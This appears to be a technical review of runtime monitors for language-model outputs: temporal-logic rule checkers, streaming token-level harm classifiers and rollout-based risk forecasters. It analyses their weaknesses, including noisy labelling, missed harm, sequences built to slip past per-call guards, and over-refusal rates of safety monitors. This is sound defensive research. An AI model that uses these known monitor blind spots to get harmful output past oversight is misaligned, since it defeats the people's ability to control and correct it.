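A banking system can record a confirmed identity as an event, but in a conversation the customer may just write "yes, that's right", which confirms their identity only if the chatbot has just asked the right question. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses the term "labelling function" for whatever turns the conversation so far into a list of the propositions that hold. This function could be a keyword search, a trained classifier or another language model, and it will sometimes be wrong.

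Runtime verification has a small literature on monitors that receive faulty information. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) mention messages from a Mars mission that arrive out of order and drones whose telemetry drops out. Their logic, EDMon, extends LTL with an operator for what a prefix determines and operators for four kinds of damage to the prefix. A step can be repeated, lost, swapped with its neighbour or replaced by a different one, and these can occur in any combination. They ask which properties are immune to a given kind of damage, and for which a monitor's verdict remains trustworthy.

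Here is how four verdicts fare under these definitions, where "yes" means that the verdict must also be true of the real sequence.

| Verdict | Step repeated | Step lost | Steps swapped | Step misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No disclosure ever occurs" is false | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "At least two disclosures occur" is true | no | yes | yes | no |
| "No disclosure until confirmation" is false | yes | no | no | no |
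| "Next *p*" is true | no | no | no | no |

For example, if a monitor has detected a disclosure, losing other steps doesn't make it less certain that the disclosure happened. But a lost step could have been the confirmation that made the disclosure acceptable.

A model's text normally reaches the monitor intact, so errors come from how the monitor reads it. A monitor that reads overlapping passages may count one disclosure twice, and one that skips passages to save computing power misses steps. If the labeller attaches an event to the neighbouring sentence, it may swap the order of two events. Misreading is probably the most common problem, and the table's last column shows that it can undermine any of the four verdicts.

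If the labeller misreads at most *m* steps and reports a disclosure at *n* + *m* steps, at least *n* of those disclosures are real. This is a reason to require several alarms before halting, as Li and colleagues' monitor does. Requiring several alarms gives less protection if errors cluster, because one confusing passage can produce enough alarms to trigger a halt.

With a noisy labeller, a permanent verdict is still permanent for the sequence of labels, but the labels may be wrong about the text. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), returns "violated" or "satisfied" only when no continuation could change that verdict, provided the labeller is perfect. If a labeller is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a series of 50 labels has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. One false "disclosure" label at the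 start would make the bank's three-state monitor report "breached" for the rest of the conversation.

They therefore offer a variant that resets the formula to its original form after each definite verdict and continues monitoring. A false label then causes only one false alarm, and an auditor can count how often a rule is broken.

But the reset can change the rule, because it happens after "satisfied" as well as after "violated". Suppose the bank's chatbot confirms a customer's identity and then reads out the balance. The confirmation satisfies "no disclosure until confirmation", so the monitor resets and then wrongly treats the balance as a disclosure without a confirmation. The developer can avoid this by having the labeller report "the customer's identity has been confirmed", which stays true, instead of "the chatbot is confirming the customer's identity now".

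### Possible but very unlikely continuations

Suppose a model that has written "I can't help with that" still goes on to write the forbidden recipe in one of every 10,000 completions. The classical verdict on "the answer contains no recipe" is then undecided, just as it would be if the model did so half the time. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a monitor that requires certainty can rarely clear an answer before it ends.

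*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) describes a monitor that always returns "true" or "false", together with a confidence level. It cites a count in which classical monitors never reach a definite verdict for 43 of 97 common specification patterns, whatever the prefix.

The new monitor works for a finite Markov chain, which is a system that moves among a finite number of states, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state. The monitor uses the current state at each step and a lower bound, *p*<sub>min</sub>, on the probability of any possible move. It doesn't need the number of states or the exact probabilities.

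The monitor builds the chain most likely to have produced the states and moves seen so far, setting each probability in proportion to how often the move occurred. If the last state has occurred before, this chain satisfies any LTL property with probability either 0 or 1, because every observed state leads to the last one along the observed path. Every state reachable from the last state can therefore lead back to it, and a run will almost surely keep visiting all of them forever. Because the monitor combines the chain with an automaton for the formula, these repeated visits also determine whether the formula holds.

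The confidence is a lower bound on a likelihood ratio, which compares how well this chain explains the observations with how well the best chain with the opposite verdict does. For the flashing light, whose presumptive verdict flipped at every step, Fischer's monitor returns "true" for "the light is on infinitely often" as soon as a state recurs, and keeps returning it while the flashing continues. For the opposite verdict, there would have to be an unseen move to permanent darkness, with probability at least *p*<sub>min</sub>. If the light has left each of its two states *n* times without making that move, the ratio is

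$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}\right)^{n}$$

With a *p*<sub>min</sub> of 0.1, this is about 8 after 20 departures from each state and about 194 after 50. Fischer proves that the confidence almost surely grows without limit and that the verdict is eventually correct.

Very little of this applies to a language model's answer. The next token depends on everything in the context, so the state is the whole context. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are 10<sup>4000</sup> possible states. This number is finite, but each new token lengthens the context, so no state recurs while the answer is growing and the monitor never starts.

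The probabilities are also far too small. With a *p*<sub>min</sub> of one in a million, even 1,000 departures would give a ratio of only 1.001, which is almost no evidence. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling can raise the bound, though perhaps not by enough.

The estimated chain also describes a text that never ends, because it contains only states that have already occurred, and an unfinished answer hasn't ended yet. Coarser states, such as "instruction" and "warning", do recur, but they wouldn't form a Markov chain, because what a model writes after an instruction depends on much more than the fact that it was an instruction.

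Fischer's monitor is designed for a system that it can only observe. A company that runs a language model can also generate many continuations of the same prefix and count how often something goes wrong.

### TRAC, from labels to interventions

TRAC combines such sampling with temporal logic. Alamdari and colleagues built it for companies that use someone else's model and can observe only its inputs and outputs. Their example rules forbid shipping a product before payment is confirmed or processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization. A step can be an agent's action, a reply or a single sentence of an answer.

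At each step, the labeller reports which propositions hold, and TRAC rewrites the formula to express what the rest of the sequence still has to do. This rewriting is called progression. For example:

- "Always *p*" becomes "false" if *p* fails now, and otherwise stays as it is.
- "Eventually *p*" becomes "true" if *p* holds now, and otherwise stays as it is.
- "*p* until *r*" becomes "true" if *r* holds now, stays as it is if only *p* holds, and becomes "false" if neither does.

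Suppose a formula requires a robot to eventually pick up a package and later put it down. Once the robot picks it up, the remaining formula is "eventually put it down". If a formula becomes "false", TRAC reports a violation and provides a record of the steps that changed the formula.

Most monitors use an automaton instead of progression, which rewrites each rule step by step. Progression keeps the rules separate, so TRAC can identify which one was broken, and a developer can add a rule without rebuilding the monitor. But progression misses some verdicts. For example, it may never reduce the always-true formula "infinitely often *a*, or eventually always not *a*" to "true". Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier monitoring research that found such formulas seldom occur in practice.

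They first tested TRAC on auditing finished logs. Language-model agents performed tasks in three simulated environments, each with rules the agents had been told to follow. One agent delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. Another cooked a meal under four rules, and a third measured a temperature under five. They compared TRAC, with a language model as its labeller, with language models that read the log and judged violations directly. Some of these judges were also given examples of each rule being kept and broken, and some were given the correct labels for every step.

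TRAC had the highest F1 scores over 40 runs, and even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that their main difficulty was relating events over time. The ground truth came from TRAC's resetting variant with perfect labels. This is a fair standard for the logic, but it makes TRAC's own convention for counting repeated violations correct by definition.

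The labellers were right about 77% to 79% of the time in the truck environment, 87% to 99% in the kitchen and 98% or 99% in the science task. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was about as accurate in the truck environment as the largest ones, so a stronger labeller may not always fix noisy labels.

A second experiment removed the labelling problem. The researchers generated sequences of random events, such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether one event occurred and another followed at some later step. They varied the gap from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10, and their accuracy fell to near chance. Frontier models did well on this simple rule, but when the rule had 16 alternative paths, they also became less accurate as the gap grew. Accuracy also dropped as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. Neither more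 precise wording nor adding the LTL formula reliably helped.

The models in the paper include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may handle the same rules, but TRAC doesn't have this difficulty with long gaps because it only has to keep the remaining formula.

For live use, TRAC adds a predictor and an intervener. The predictor continues the sequence several times and counts the share of continuations in which a rule is broken. In the experiments, it looked three steps ahead. When the estimated risk passed a threshold, TRAC intervened in one of three ways:

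- It generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added the remaining formula to the agent's prompt, in ordinary language, with an instruction to double-check.
- It took the next action from a copy of the same model which had been told only to obey the rules, and not to complete the task.

Across 40 runs per method, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions than with none, and the agents did about as well at their tasks. No single intervention worked best everywhere, so a company would have to find out in advance which one suits its product. Picking the best of three after the fact also makes the results look somewhat better than they are. The researchers avoided models so capable that violations would be rare, so a stronger model might benefit less.

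The predictor's estimates are approximate. It sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while the agents acted at 0.2, so its simulated futures were more varied than the agents' real behaviour. It also assumed that no new input would arrive during the next three steps, although a real environment responds to each action. That assumption would hold within a single answer, where the model continues without new input. But TRAC's experiments covered only agents' actions, so its performance on the sentences of an answer is unknown.

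### Temporal rules for conversations

Actions are easier to label than prose. When an agent calls a tool, such as a program that issues refunds, the monitor can identify the action exactly from the call's name. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that applies rules to these calls, including "refund only after a policy check", "at most two transfers" and a ban on changing a file after a money-laundering check. The paper tests each rule with a short sequence that breaks it, though every call would be legitimate in another context. ContrAgent caught all the violations and raised no false alarm on a compliant sequence. A guard that checks each call by itself caught none, because the sequences were designed to get past that kind of check.

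Even with exact labels, some information comes too late to act on. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces temporal rules while the model generates a tool call, but its rules can refer only to what tools returned at earlier steps. For example, they can't forbid opening a file that turns out to contain passwords, because the contents are unknown until the agent opens it.

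TemporalGuard, which Cohen and colleagues presented in *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (2026), applies temporal logic to conversations. According to *SoK* (2026), Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues' survey of formal methods for fact-checking, it treats a conversation as a sequence of messages, turns each message into propositions and checks them against a policy. The policies use past-time linear temporal logic (LTL), whose operators refer to the current and earlier steps. For example, "once *p*" means that *p* holds now or held at some earlier step. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents another system based on temporal logic, also describes TemporalGuard's policies as constraints on the conversation up to the moment of the check.

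A rule in past-time LTL refers only to the current and earlier messages, so its verdict is never undecided. The bank's rule becomes "if the chatbot discloses account details now, it has once confirmed the customer's identity", which is either true or false after each message. However, the developer can no longer express requirements about the future, such as every claim eventually getting a source. Past-time LTL also has no counters. It can express "this is the third request for the code" by nesting "once" inside itself, but it can't express "the user has made more requests than the chatbot has refused", because the two numbers have no limit.

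TemporalGuard treats each whole message as one step, so its rules apply between turns. To halt an answer halfway through, a similar monitor would need a label for each sentence or token, which would require a labeller that can handle incomplete text.

Someone also has to write the policies. *SpecGuard* (2026), which monitors conversations for jailbreaks spread over several turns, notes that a self-driving car's monitor can take its rules from traffic law. Safe dialogue has no equivalent, so *SpecGuard* had to create its own rules from scratch. Broad rules block harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, and narrow ones miss attacks made up of innocent-looking messages. The paper also claims to be the first to apply runtime verification to a language model's conversation, which seems too strong given TemporalGuard and the earlier *RvLLM* (2025).

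In *RvLLM*, experts in the relevant field write the rules in a purpose-built language. The system then derives consequences from the rules and compares them with the model's output. It performed well on three tasks that depend on specialist knowledge, but the language can't yet express more complex constraints.

Expert rules suit harms that an expert can define precisely, such as disclosing an account balance too early. It is much harder to define when an answer as a whole is misleading. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no generally adopted specification of what an automated fact-checker should guarantee, beyond getting its assigned task right. They consider this a bigger obstacle than any shortage of formal tools.

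## Detecting the point at which an answer becomes harmful

Nobody has written rules that cover every harmful answer, so most monitors learn from examples. Developers collect answers that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and train a classifier to predict the labels. The labels usually apply to whole answers and don't mark where the harm begins, which the monitor has to detect.

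### Why complete answers are poor training for prefixes

A classifier trained only on complete answers may misjudge a partial one. Suppose someone asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, and the model begins, "Most front doors use a pin tumbler lock." In the training data, a harmless reply to such a question usually contains a refusal or a suggestion to call a locksmith. This prefix contains neither, so the classifier may treat it as a short answer that complied with the request, even though the next sentence might suggest calling a locksmith.

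The classifier can also detect harm too late. *Run One, Get Two* (2026), which presents a monitor that reuses the monitored model's internal computations, warns against training only on the label at the last token. A monitor trained this way may classify finished answers accurately but fail to detect harm early, because nothing in its training showed when the harm began.

To measure the loss in performance, Li and colleagues trained four models to judge complete answers, then applied them to growing prefixes. The last column of the table gives the macro F1 of their monitor, which they trained to detect harm in partial answers.

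| Model | Complete answers | Growing prefixes | Trained for prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 96.44 | 93.21 | |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The largest model's score fell the most, from 92.75 to 78.60. Its false alarm rate rose to 36.8% even under lenient settings, which required ten prefixes to score above 0.9 before the answer counted as harmful. Li and colleagues tested thresholds up to 0.9 and counts up to ten, and the highest values worked best, so a still more lenient rule might have narrowed the gap. The 7-billion-parameter model was also oddly weak on complete answers, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored more than five points higher.

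Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) later found a much smaller loss in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They trained five classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on only the first part of each answer. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. Given the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers scored about 85% to 95% as high as they did on the whole answer. The best of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored about 0.78 on the first 30% and 0.885 on the whole answer.

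These results are probably compatible. The area under the curve depends only on whether harmful answers score higher than harmless ones at the same stage, and a classifier can preserve that ranking while all its scores rise or fall as the text grows. A running monitor, however, has to apply some threshold at every stage. With the threshold that suited complete answers, Llama Guard flagged almost everything when it had seen only the prompt. Mishra and colleagues also tested fixed points in the answer and never ran a monitor that halts at its first alarm, so their scores don't reflect the added risk of a false alarm when an answer is checked hundreds of times.

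### FineHarm and the Streaming Content Monitor

To train a monitor on prefixes, Li and colleagues needed a label for every token. They built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers, from a larger collection of 43,628. Most of the answers came from WildGuard, an existing dataset, and the rest from a language model without safety training, which they used to produce more harmful answers.

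A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless. The researchers kept answers labelled harmful only if they had at least one harmful sentence, and answers labelled harmless only if they had none. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful, and all other words as harmless. The researchers reasoned that words such as "of" and "and" seldom carry harmful intent.

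In the floor cleaner example, suppose the language model labels only the third sentence, "Then add two cups of ammonia and stir," as harmful. The software would mark "add", "cups", "ammonia" and "stir". That would make "add" the first harmful token, although "Then add" could also begin a safe cleaning tip. The labels are based on the whole sentence, so a monitor trained on them has to predict how a sentence will end.

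Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of marking harmful words. They marked tokens to which a model without safety training gave a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did, and, separately, words that GPT-4o-mini deleted when asked to make the answer harmless. On inspection, they judged both methods unreasonable. Monitors trained on these labels reached macro F1 scores of 89.92 and 92.76, compared with 97.91 for the noun, verb and adjective rule. But this score measures whether the monitor classifies whole answers correctly, so it is weak evidence that the marked words are the harmful ones. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a rival test set, argues that such heuristic labels are unreliable for evaluating exactly where harm begins.

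The filter may also have made the task easier. It kept 91% of the harmful answers but only 55% of the harmless ones, presumably because the language model considered at least one sentence in each discarded harmless answer harmful. Those discarded answers are the sensitive but acceptable ones on which a monitor is most likely to raise a false alarm.

The Streaming Content Monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two scorers attached. The token scorer gives each token a probability of being harmful, using the prompt and the text so far. The whole-answer scorer works only at the last token and judges the complete text. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

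$$L=\alpha L_{\text{token}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{whole}}+\beta L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first two are ordinary classification losses, which grow as a scorer's probabilities move away from the labels. The third enforces a piece of logic: if the whole answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be. Let *h* be the probability that the whole answer is harmful and *m* the highest score of any single token. Then

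$$L_{\text{consistency}}=-\log(1-h+hm)$$

If the whole-answer scorer returns 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95, the loss is only 0.05. When *h* is close to zero, the loss is close to zero whatever the tokens score, so this term penalizes missed harm but not false alarms on harmless answers. This fits the experiments, in which removing the consistency loss raised the 7-billion-parameter monitor's precision on harmful answers from 97.1% to 99.0% but lowered its recall from 97.2% to 92.4%.

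After training, the developers remove the whole-answer scorer. The token scorer runs beside the language model and counts the tokens that score above a threshold, whether or not they are adjacent. The system stops the generation when the count reaches *k*. Li and colleagues call this delay-*k* detection, and they set *k* to 4 for all three monitor sizes.

If a monitor reproduced the floor cleaner labels exactly, a *k* of 1 would halt the answer at "add", a *k* of 3 at "ammonia" and a *k* of 4 at "stir". A *k* of 5 would never halt it, because the sentence has only four marked words. Raising *k* lowered recall in this way in Li and colleagues' experiment, though it also raised precision. Most harmful answers in FineHarm are much longer. Those written for harmful prompts average 416 words, about 136 of them marked, so waiting for four matters little there. Li and colleagues suggest a low *k*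 for children's services, where a miss is worse, and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

The monitor's macro F1 was above 95 at every size, and its best score was within 0.3 points of that of the best judge of complete answers. On average, it halted harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, or about 75 words in an answer of average length. About half of the halts came within the first 10% of the answer, and over 80% within the first 30%. These percentages are measured from the start of the answer, not the start of the harm, so they don't show whether the monitor reacted to harmful text or halted before there was any.

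Li and colleagues also found that the monitor mostly halts on nouns and verbs, which they take as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. But it would do the same if it had only learned the labelling rule, which never marks a preposition.

### How far the prompt alone would get

A monitor can score well on FineHarm without locating any harm, because the prompt gives so much away. The dataset contains these numbers of answers:

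| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 12,677 | 6,091 |
| Harmless prompt | 160 | 10,154 |

A rule that flags every answer to a harmful prompt, regardless of the answer's content, would flag 18,768 answers. Of these, 12,677 are harmful, for a precision of 67.5%. The rule would miss only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers, for a recall of 98.8%.

| | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Macro F1 |
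|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only rule | 67.5% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on growing prefixes | 67.9% | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.6 |

The weak baseline therefore performs almost exactly like a rule that doesn't depend on the answer. Li and colleagues don't make this comparison. It is inferred from their published counts for the whole dataset, whereas their scores come from a tenth of it, sampled to have similar proportions. Matching totals don't prove that the baseline flags the same answers as the rule. The smaller baselines had clearly higher precision, so they must have used something other than this rule. Still, the most likely explanation is that the 7-billion-parameter judge flagged nearly every answer to a harmful prompt within its first few words, before a refusal became clear.

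The Streaming Content Monitor can't be relying on the prompt alone, since it raised false alarms on only 2.3% of harmless answers. But it could achieve most of its accuracy by combining the prompt with signs that the model has started to comply or refuse. Those signs tend to appear in the opening words. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, four of the five classifiers made most of their improvement within the first 10% of the answer. A third cue may come from how the data was made. About 41% of the harmful answers in the original collection came from the model without safety training, and none of the harmless ones did, so a monitor could partly be recognising that model's style.

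The prompt is a much worse guide to whether an answer is harmful when models usually refuse. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The prompts' sources had labelled 53% of them malicious, but at least 93% of the answers to those malicious prompts were safe. A rule that flagged every answer to a prompt labelled malicious would therefore have a precision of at most 7%.

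*SingProbe Technical Report* raises the same concern about test sets in general, because most harmful answers become harmful near the start, so a monitor can look effective by reacting to the query or to early wording. The report's test set, SingStreamBench, includes safe refusals of unsafe queries, and a good monitor should not flag these refusals.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of monitors from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3Guard-Gen checks complete text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream checks each token as it arrives, using small classifiers attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

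Each verdict is safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial level is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy of whoever runs the service. To find controversial examples, the team trained stricter and looser classifiers on one half of the data, applied them to the other half and collected the cases on which they disagreed. The monitor treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The choice of mode can make a large difference to the F1 score, which for the largest streaming monitor is 90.9 in strict mode and 70.5 in loose mode on the team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive answers.

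To train the streaming monitor, the team had to turn labels for whole answers into labels for tokens. For every prefix of an answer labelled unsafe or controversial, the procedure has two tests:

1. Several language models each continue the prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges the completed texts. The prefix fails this test if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judges the prefix by itself, with instructions not to predict what comes next.

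The boundary is the first token at which both tests classify the text as unsafe. That token and all later ones get the same label as the whole answer, and all earlier ones are labeled safe. The team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

The second test is needed because sampled completions, or rollouts, can place the boundary at a harmless token. Suppose 90 of 100 completions of the floor cleaner recipe continue "Then add two cups of" with "ammonia". The prefix fails the first test, but the judge passes it because it contains nothing dangerous yet, so the boundary isn't placed there. Once "ammonia" is added, the prefix fails both tests. Rollouts alone measure the risk of future harm, and adding the judge lets the procedure detect where the text becomes harmful.

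The two datasets would label the same sentence quite differently:

| | Then | add | two | cups | of | ammonia | and | stir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | | harmful | | harmful | | harmful | | harmful |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | | | | | | harmful | harmful | harmful |

Once a text becomes unsafe under Qwen's labels, it never becomes safe again, as with a bad prefix, whereas FineHarm's labels switch on and off. This difference affects which halting rule makes sense. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when two consecutive tokens are unsafe or controversial, which happens here at "and". The same rule would never fire on a monitor that reproduced FineHarm's labels, because no two marked words are adjacent. Such a monitor needs a count like *k*.

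Requiring two alarms in a row before halting is meant to filter out isolated errors. If a monitor errs independently on one harmless token in a thousand, this rule would cut the false alarm rate on 500-token answers from 39% to about 0.05%. The benefit is smaller when errors cluster, but the rule delays a halt by only one token when the alarm is real and persists.

On seven English benchmarks for answers, the streaming monitors had average F1 scores of 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1, from smallest to largest. The versions that read complete answers scored 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9, so judging text midway lowered F1 by about two to three points. Each average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. This somewhat inflates both families' scores, since a company has to pick a mode in advance.

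The report also tests timing. Annotators often disagreed about which token was the first unsafe one, so the team asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence instead and discarded the answers on which they still disagreed. In 86.0% of the remaining 813 answers, the monitor's first alarm fell within that sentence. In 66.8% of 569 samples that also contained the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the monitor detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens. The discarded answers probably had the least clear boundaries, so performance on all harmful answers may be lower. Kavumba and colleagues later used this kind of sentence-level timing test to compare boundary detection with forecasting.

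Reading each token once also takes much less computation than judging every prefix from scratch. In the team's comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen reread the whole answer after every 32 new tokens. For a 512-token answer, that means processing 4,352 tokens of answer text instead of 512, and the gap widens as answers get longer.

Other researchers have found more false alarms than these scores suggest. *FreoStream* gives the example of a text on preventing overdoses, in which a streaming monitor may block the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word. In tests on harmless requests that sound dangerous, with GPT-4o writing the answers, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream had an average over-refusal rate of 28.4% and the largest 11.4%. Another comparison in the paper gives 16.7% for the largest. These requests were chosen to be difficult, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be lower. The results also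 come from a paper that presents a competing system. The largest monitor missed more jailbreak attempts than the smallest, 24.0% against 17.2% with GPT-4o.

### Token verdicts without token labels

Token labels are expensive and disputable, and they have to be remade when the policy changes. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that these labels are unnecessary. A safeguard that judges complete answers still processes the text one token at a time, so they think its internal state must already register risk along the way. Their method tries to read that information directly.

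At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers that mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active features, drawn from a much larger set. Each feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as violence or private data. NExT-Guard uses labelled examples to find the features associated with harm:

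1. It runs complete safe and unsafe examples through the safeguard and records the highest activation of each feature anywhere in each example.
2. It scores each feature by how well that value separates the two groups.
3. It keeps the features with the highest scores, typically 32 of them.

The score of feature *j* is the difference between its average values on unsafe and safe examples, divided by the sum of its standard deviations:

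$$s_j=\frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

Suppose a feature averages 6 on unsafe examples and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Its score is the difference between the averages divided by the sum of the standard deviations, or 5 / 2.5 = 2. A feature with the same averages but standard deviations of 8 and 2 scores only 0.5. During generation, the monitor multiplies each feature's activation at the current token by its score and adds the results. If the two features have activations of 3 and 1, the token's risk is 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5, and the system halts the answer if this exceeds a threshold.

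The method needs labels only for whole example texts, not for individual tokens. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because a developer can use a published autoencoder made for the safeguard's base model. However, they mention training an autoencoder on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen when describing their experiments.

Averaged over three benchmarks for answers, NExT-Guard had an F1 of 84.3. The best competing streaming monitor had 77.0, and the best safeguard that reads complete answers had 78.0. The lead comes entirely from one benchmark:

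| | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |

Datasets differ in what they count as harmful. Every other monitor in the comparison did badly on SafeRLHF, including the safeguard from which NExT-Guard takes its features. NExT-Guard chose those features using examples from public safety datasets, so they may reflect SafeRLHF's definition of harm. That would be useful to a company with its own definition, but it wouldn't mean the method is better at detecting harm from a prefix.

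The method reached F1 scores between 80 and 85 on Qwen3-8B, a general model not trained as a safeguard, provided the features came from a middle or late layer. This also casts doubt on the explanation that safeguards already contain the necessary signals. The relevant information seems to come largely from ordinary language training.

To test timing, annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 answers chosen because the unsafe parts were easy to locate. Fang and colleagues then compared the positions of each monitor's first alarms with those of the annotators' first marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor had many more alarms near the beginning than the annotators had marks, while NExT-Guard's alarms followed the annotators' distribution closely. This supports the suspicion that the Streaming Content Monitor's early halts are partly reactions to the prompt or the opening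 words. But because the comparison is between overall distributions, a monitor could match the annotators' distribution while being too early on some answers and too late on others. The share of alarms that fall in the right sentence is therefore a more informative measure.

### When there is no single harmful token

Even in the floor cleaner example, "ammonia" is harmful only because "bleach" came eleven words earlier. Ammonia by itself is a common cleaning product. The label marks the token at which the text contains enough to be dangerous, but if the answer stops just before that token, the reader already has half of the recipe.

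Some harms have no single decisive word. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a 236-token answer that ridicules someone through a series of politely worded suggestions, none of them clearly harmful on its own. The monitor's risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated and first passed 0.5 at token 105, a formatting token. By then, the system had released four suggestions, and the halt withheld six more and a closing reassurance. The paper notes that token 105 was not annotated as the onset of harm and that the reader was exposed to some of the harm.

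Real policies don't specify, for example, how many demeaning suggestions make an answer harmful, so one annotator may object to the second and another to the sixth. If a policy set the number at five, the fifth suggestion would complete a bad prefix. Without such a number, a single "first harmful token" records a convention about how much is too much. The lack of a threshold may partly explain why the annotators of Qwen's test set disagreed about tokens, and it is an argument for judging larger units, as *SentGuard* does with sentences.

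Some systems avoid labelling an onset at all. *TRACE* (2026) estimates a small hazard *q* at each token and combines the hazards into a running risk:

$$R_t=1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_t)$$

Training compares only the final risk with the label of the whole answer. If every token has a hazard of 2%, the risk passes 50% at the 35th token, though that token is no worse than the 34 before it. The paper therefore warns that crossing the threshold doesn't identify where harm begins. A cumulative risk suits harm that builds up gradually, but it can never fall, even after a correction. Long harmless answers are also a problem, because even a hazard of 0.1% per token adds up to a risk of 50% after about 700 tokens.

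*Run One, Get Two* keeps onset labels but allows for answers that have none. A teacher model tries to locate the start of the unsafe content in each harmful answer. If it can't find one, only the last token counts as unsafe, and the earlier sampled tokens count as safe. The monitor therefore learns to flag such answers only at the end, when halting no longer prevents anything. In the series of insults, the reader would see all ten suggestions. A more useful label for such a passage might be a range, from the first token at which any annotator objects to the first at which all of them do. An alarm before the range would count as premature and one after it as late, and the test could separately report how many suggestions the reader had seen.

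## Forecasting whether an answer will become harmful

A forecaster estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, so its training data needs a label only for each complete answer, without marking where the harm begins. This suits cases like the series of polite insults, where no single word makes the answer harmful but the harm may be predictable before the answer is finished.

### Estimating future risk

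Let *J* be a judge that returns 1 if a complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For a prompt *x* and a prefix of *t* tokens, the future risk is the judge's average verdict over everything the model might write next:

$$r_t=\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,\;y_1\dots y_t\,w)\big],\qquad w\sim p(\,\cdot\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

Here *w* is a continuation that runs to the end of the answer. There are far too many continuations to average over them all, so researchers sample some. Suppose the floor cleaner chatbot has written "Open a window before you start." Software completes this prefix 16 times, and the judge finds the dangerous recipe in six completions. The estimated risk is 6/16, or 37.5%.

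Another 16 rollouts might give four harmful completions, or nine. The typical size of this sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_t(1-r_t)}{16}}$$

which is at most 0.125, when the risk is 50%, and shrinks as the risk approaches 0 or 1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give the general formula and note that a precise estimate can require many samples. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Small risks are especially hard to measure this way. If the true risk is 1%, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16 completions is harmful.

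Live rollouts would also take a lot of computation. Checking a 500-token answer after every token, with 16 completions each time, would mean generating about two million extra tokens. TRAC samples continuations live, but only three steps ahead. Developers more often use rollouts to train a classifier, which can then predict the risk of a new prefix in a single step.

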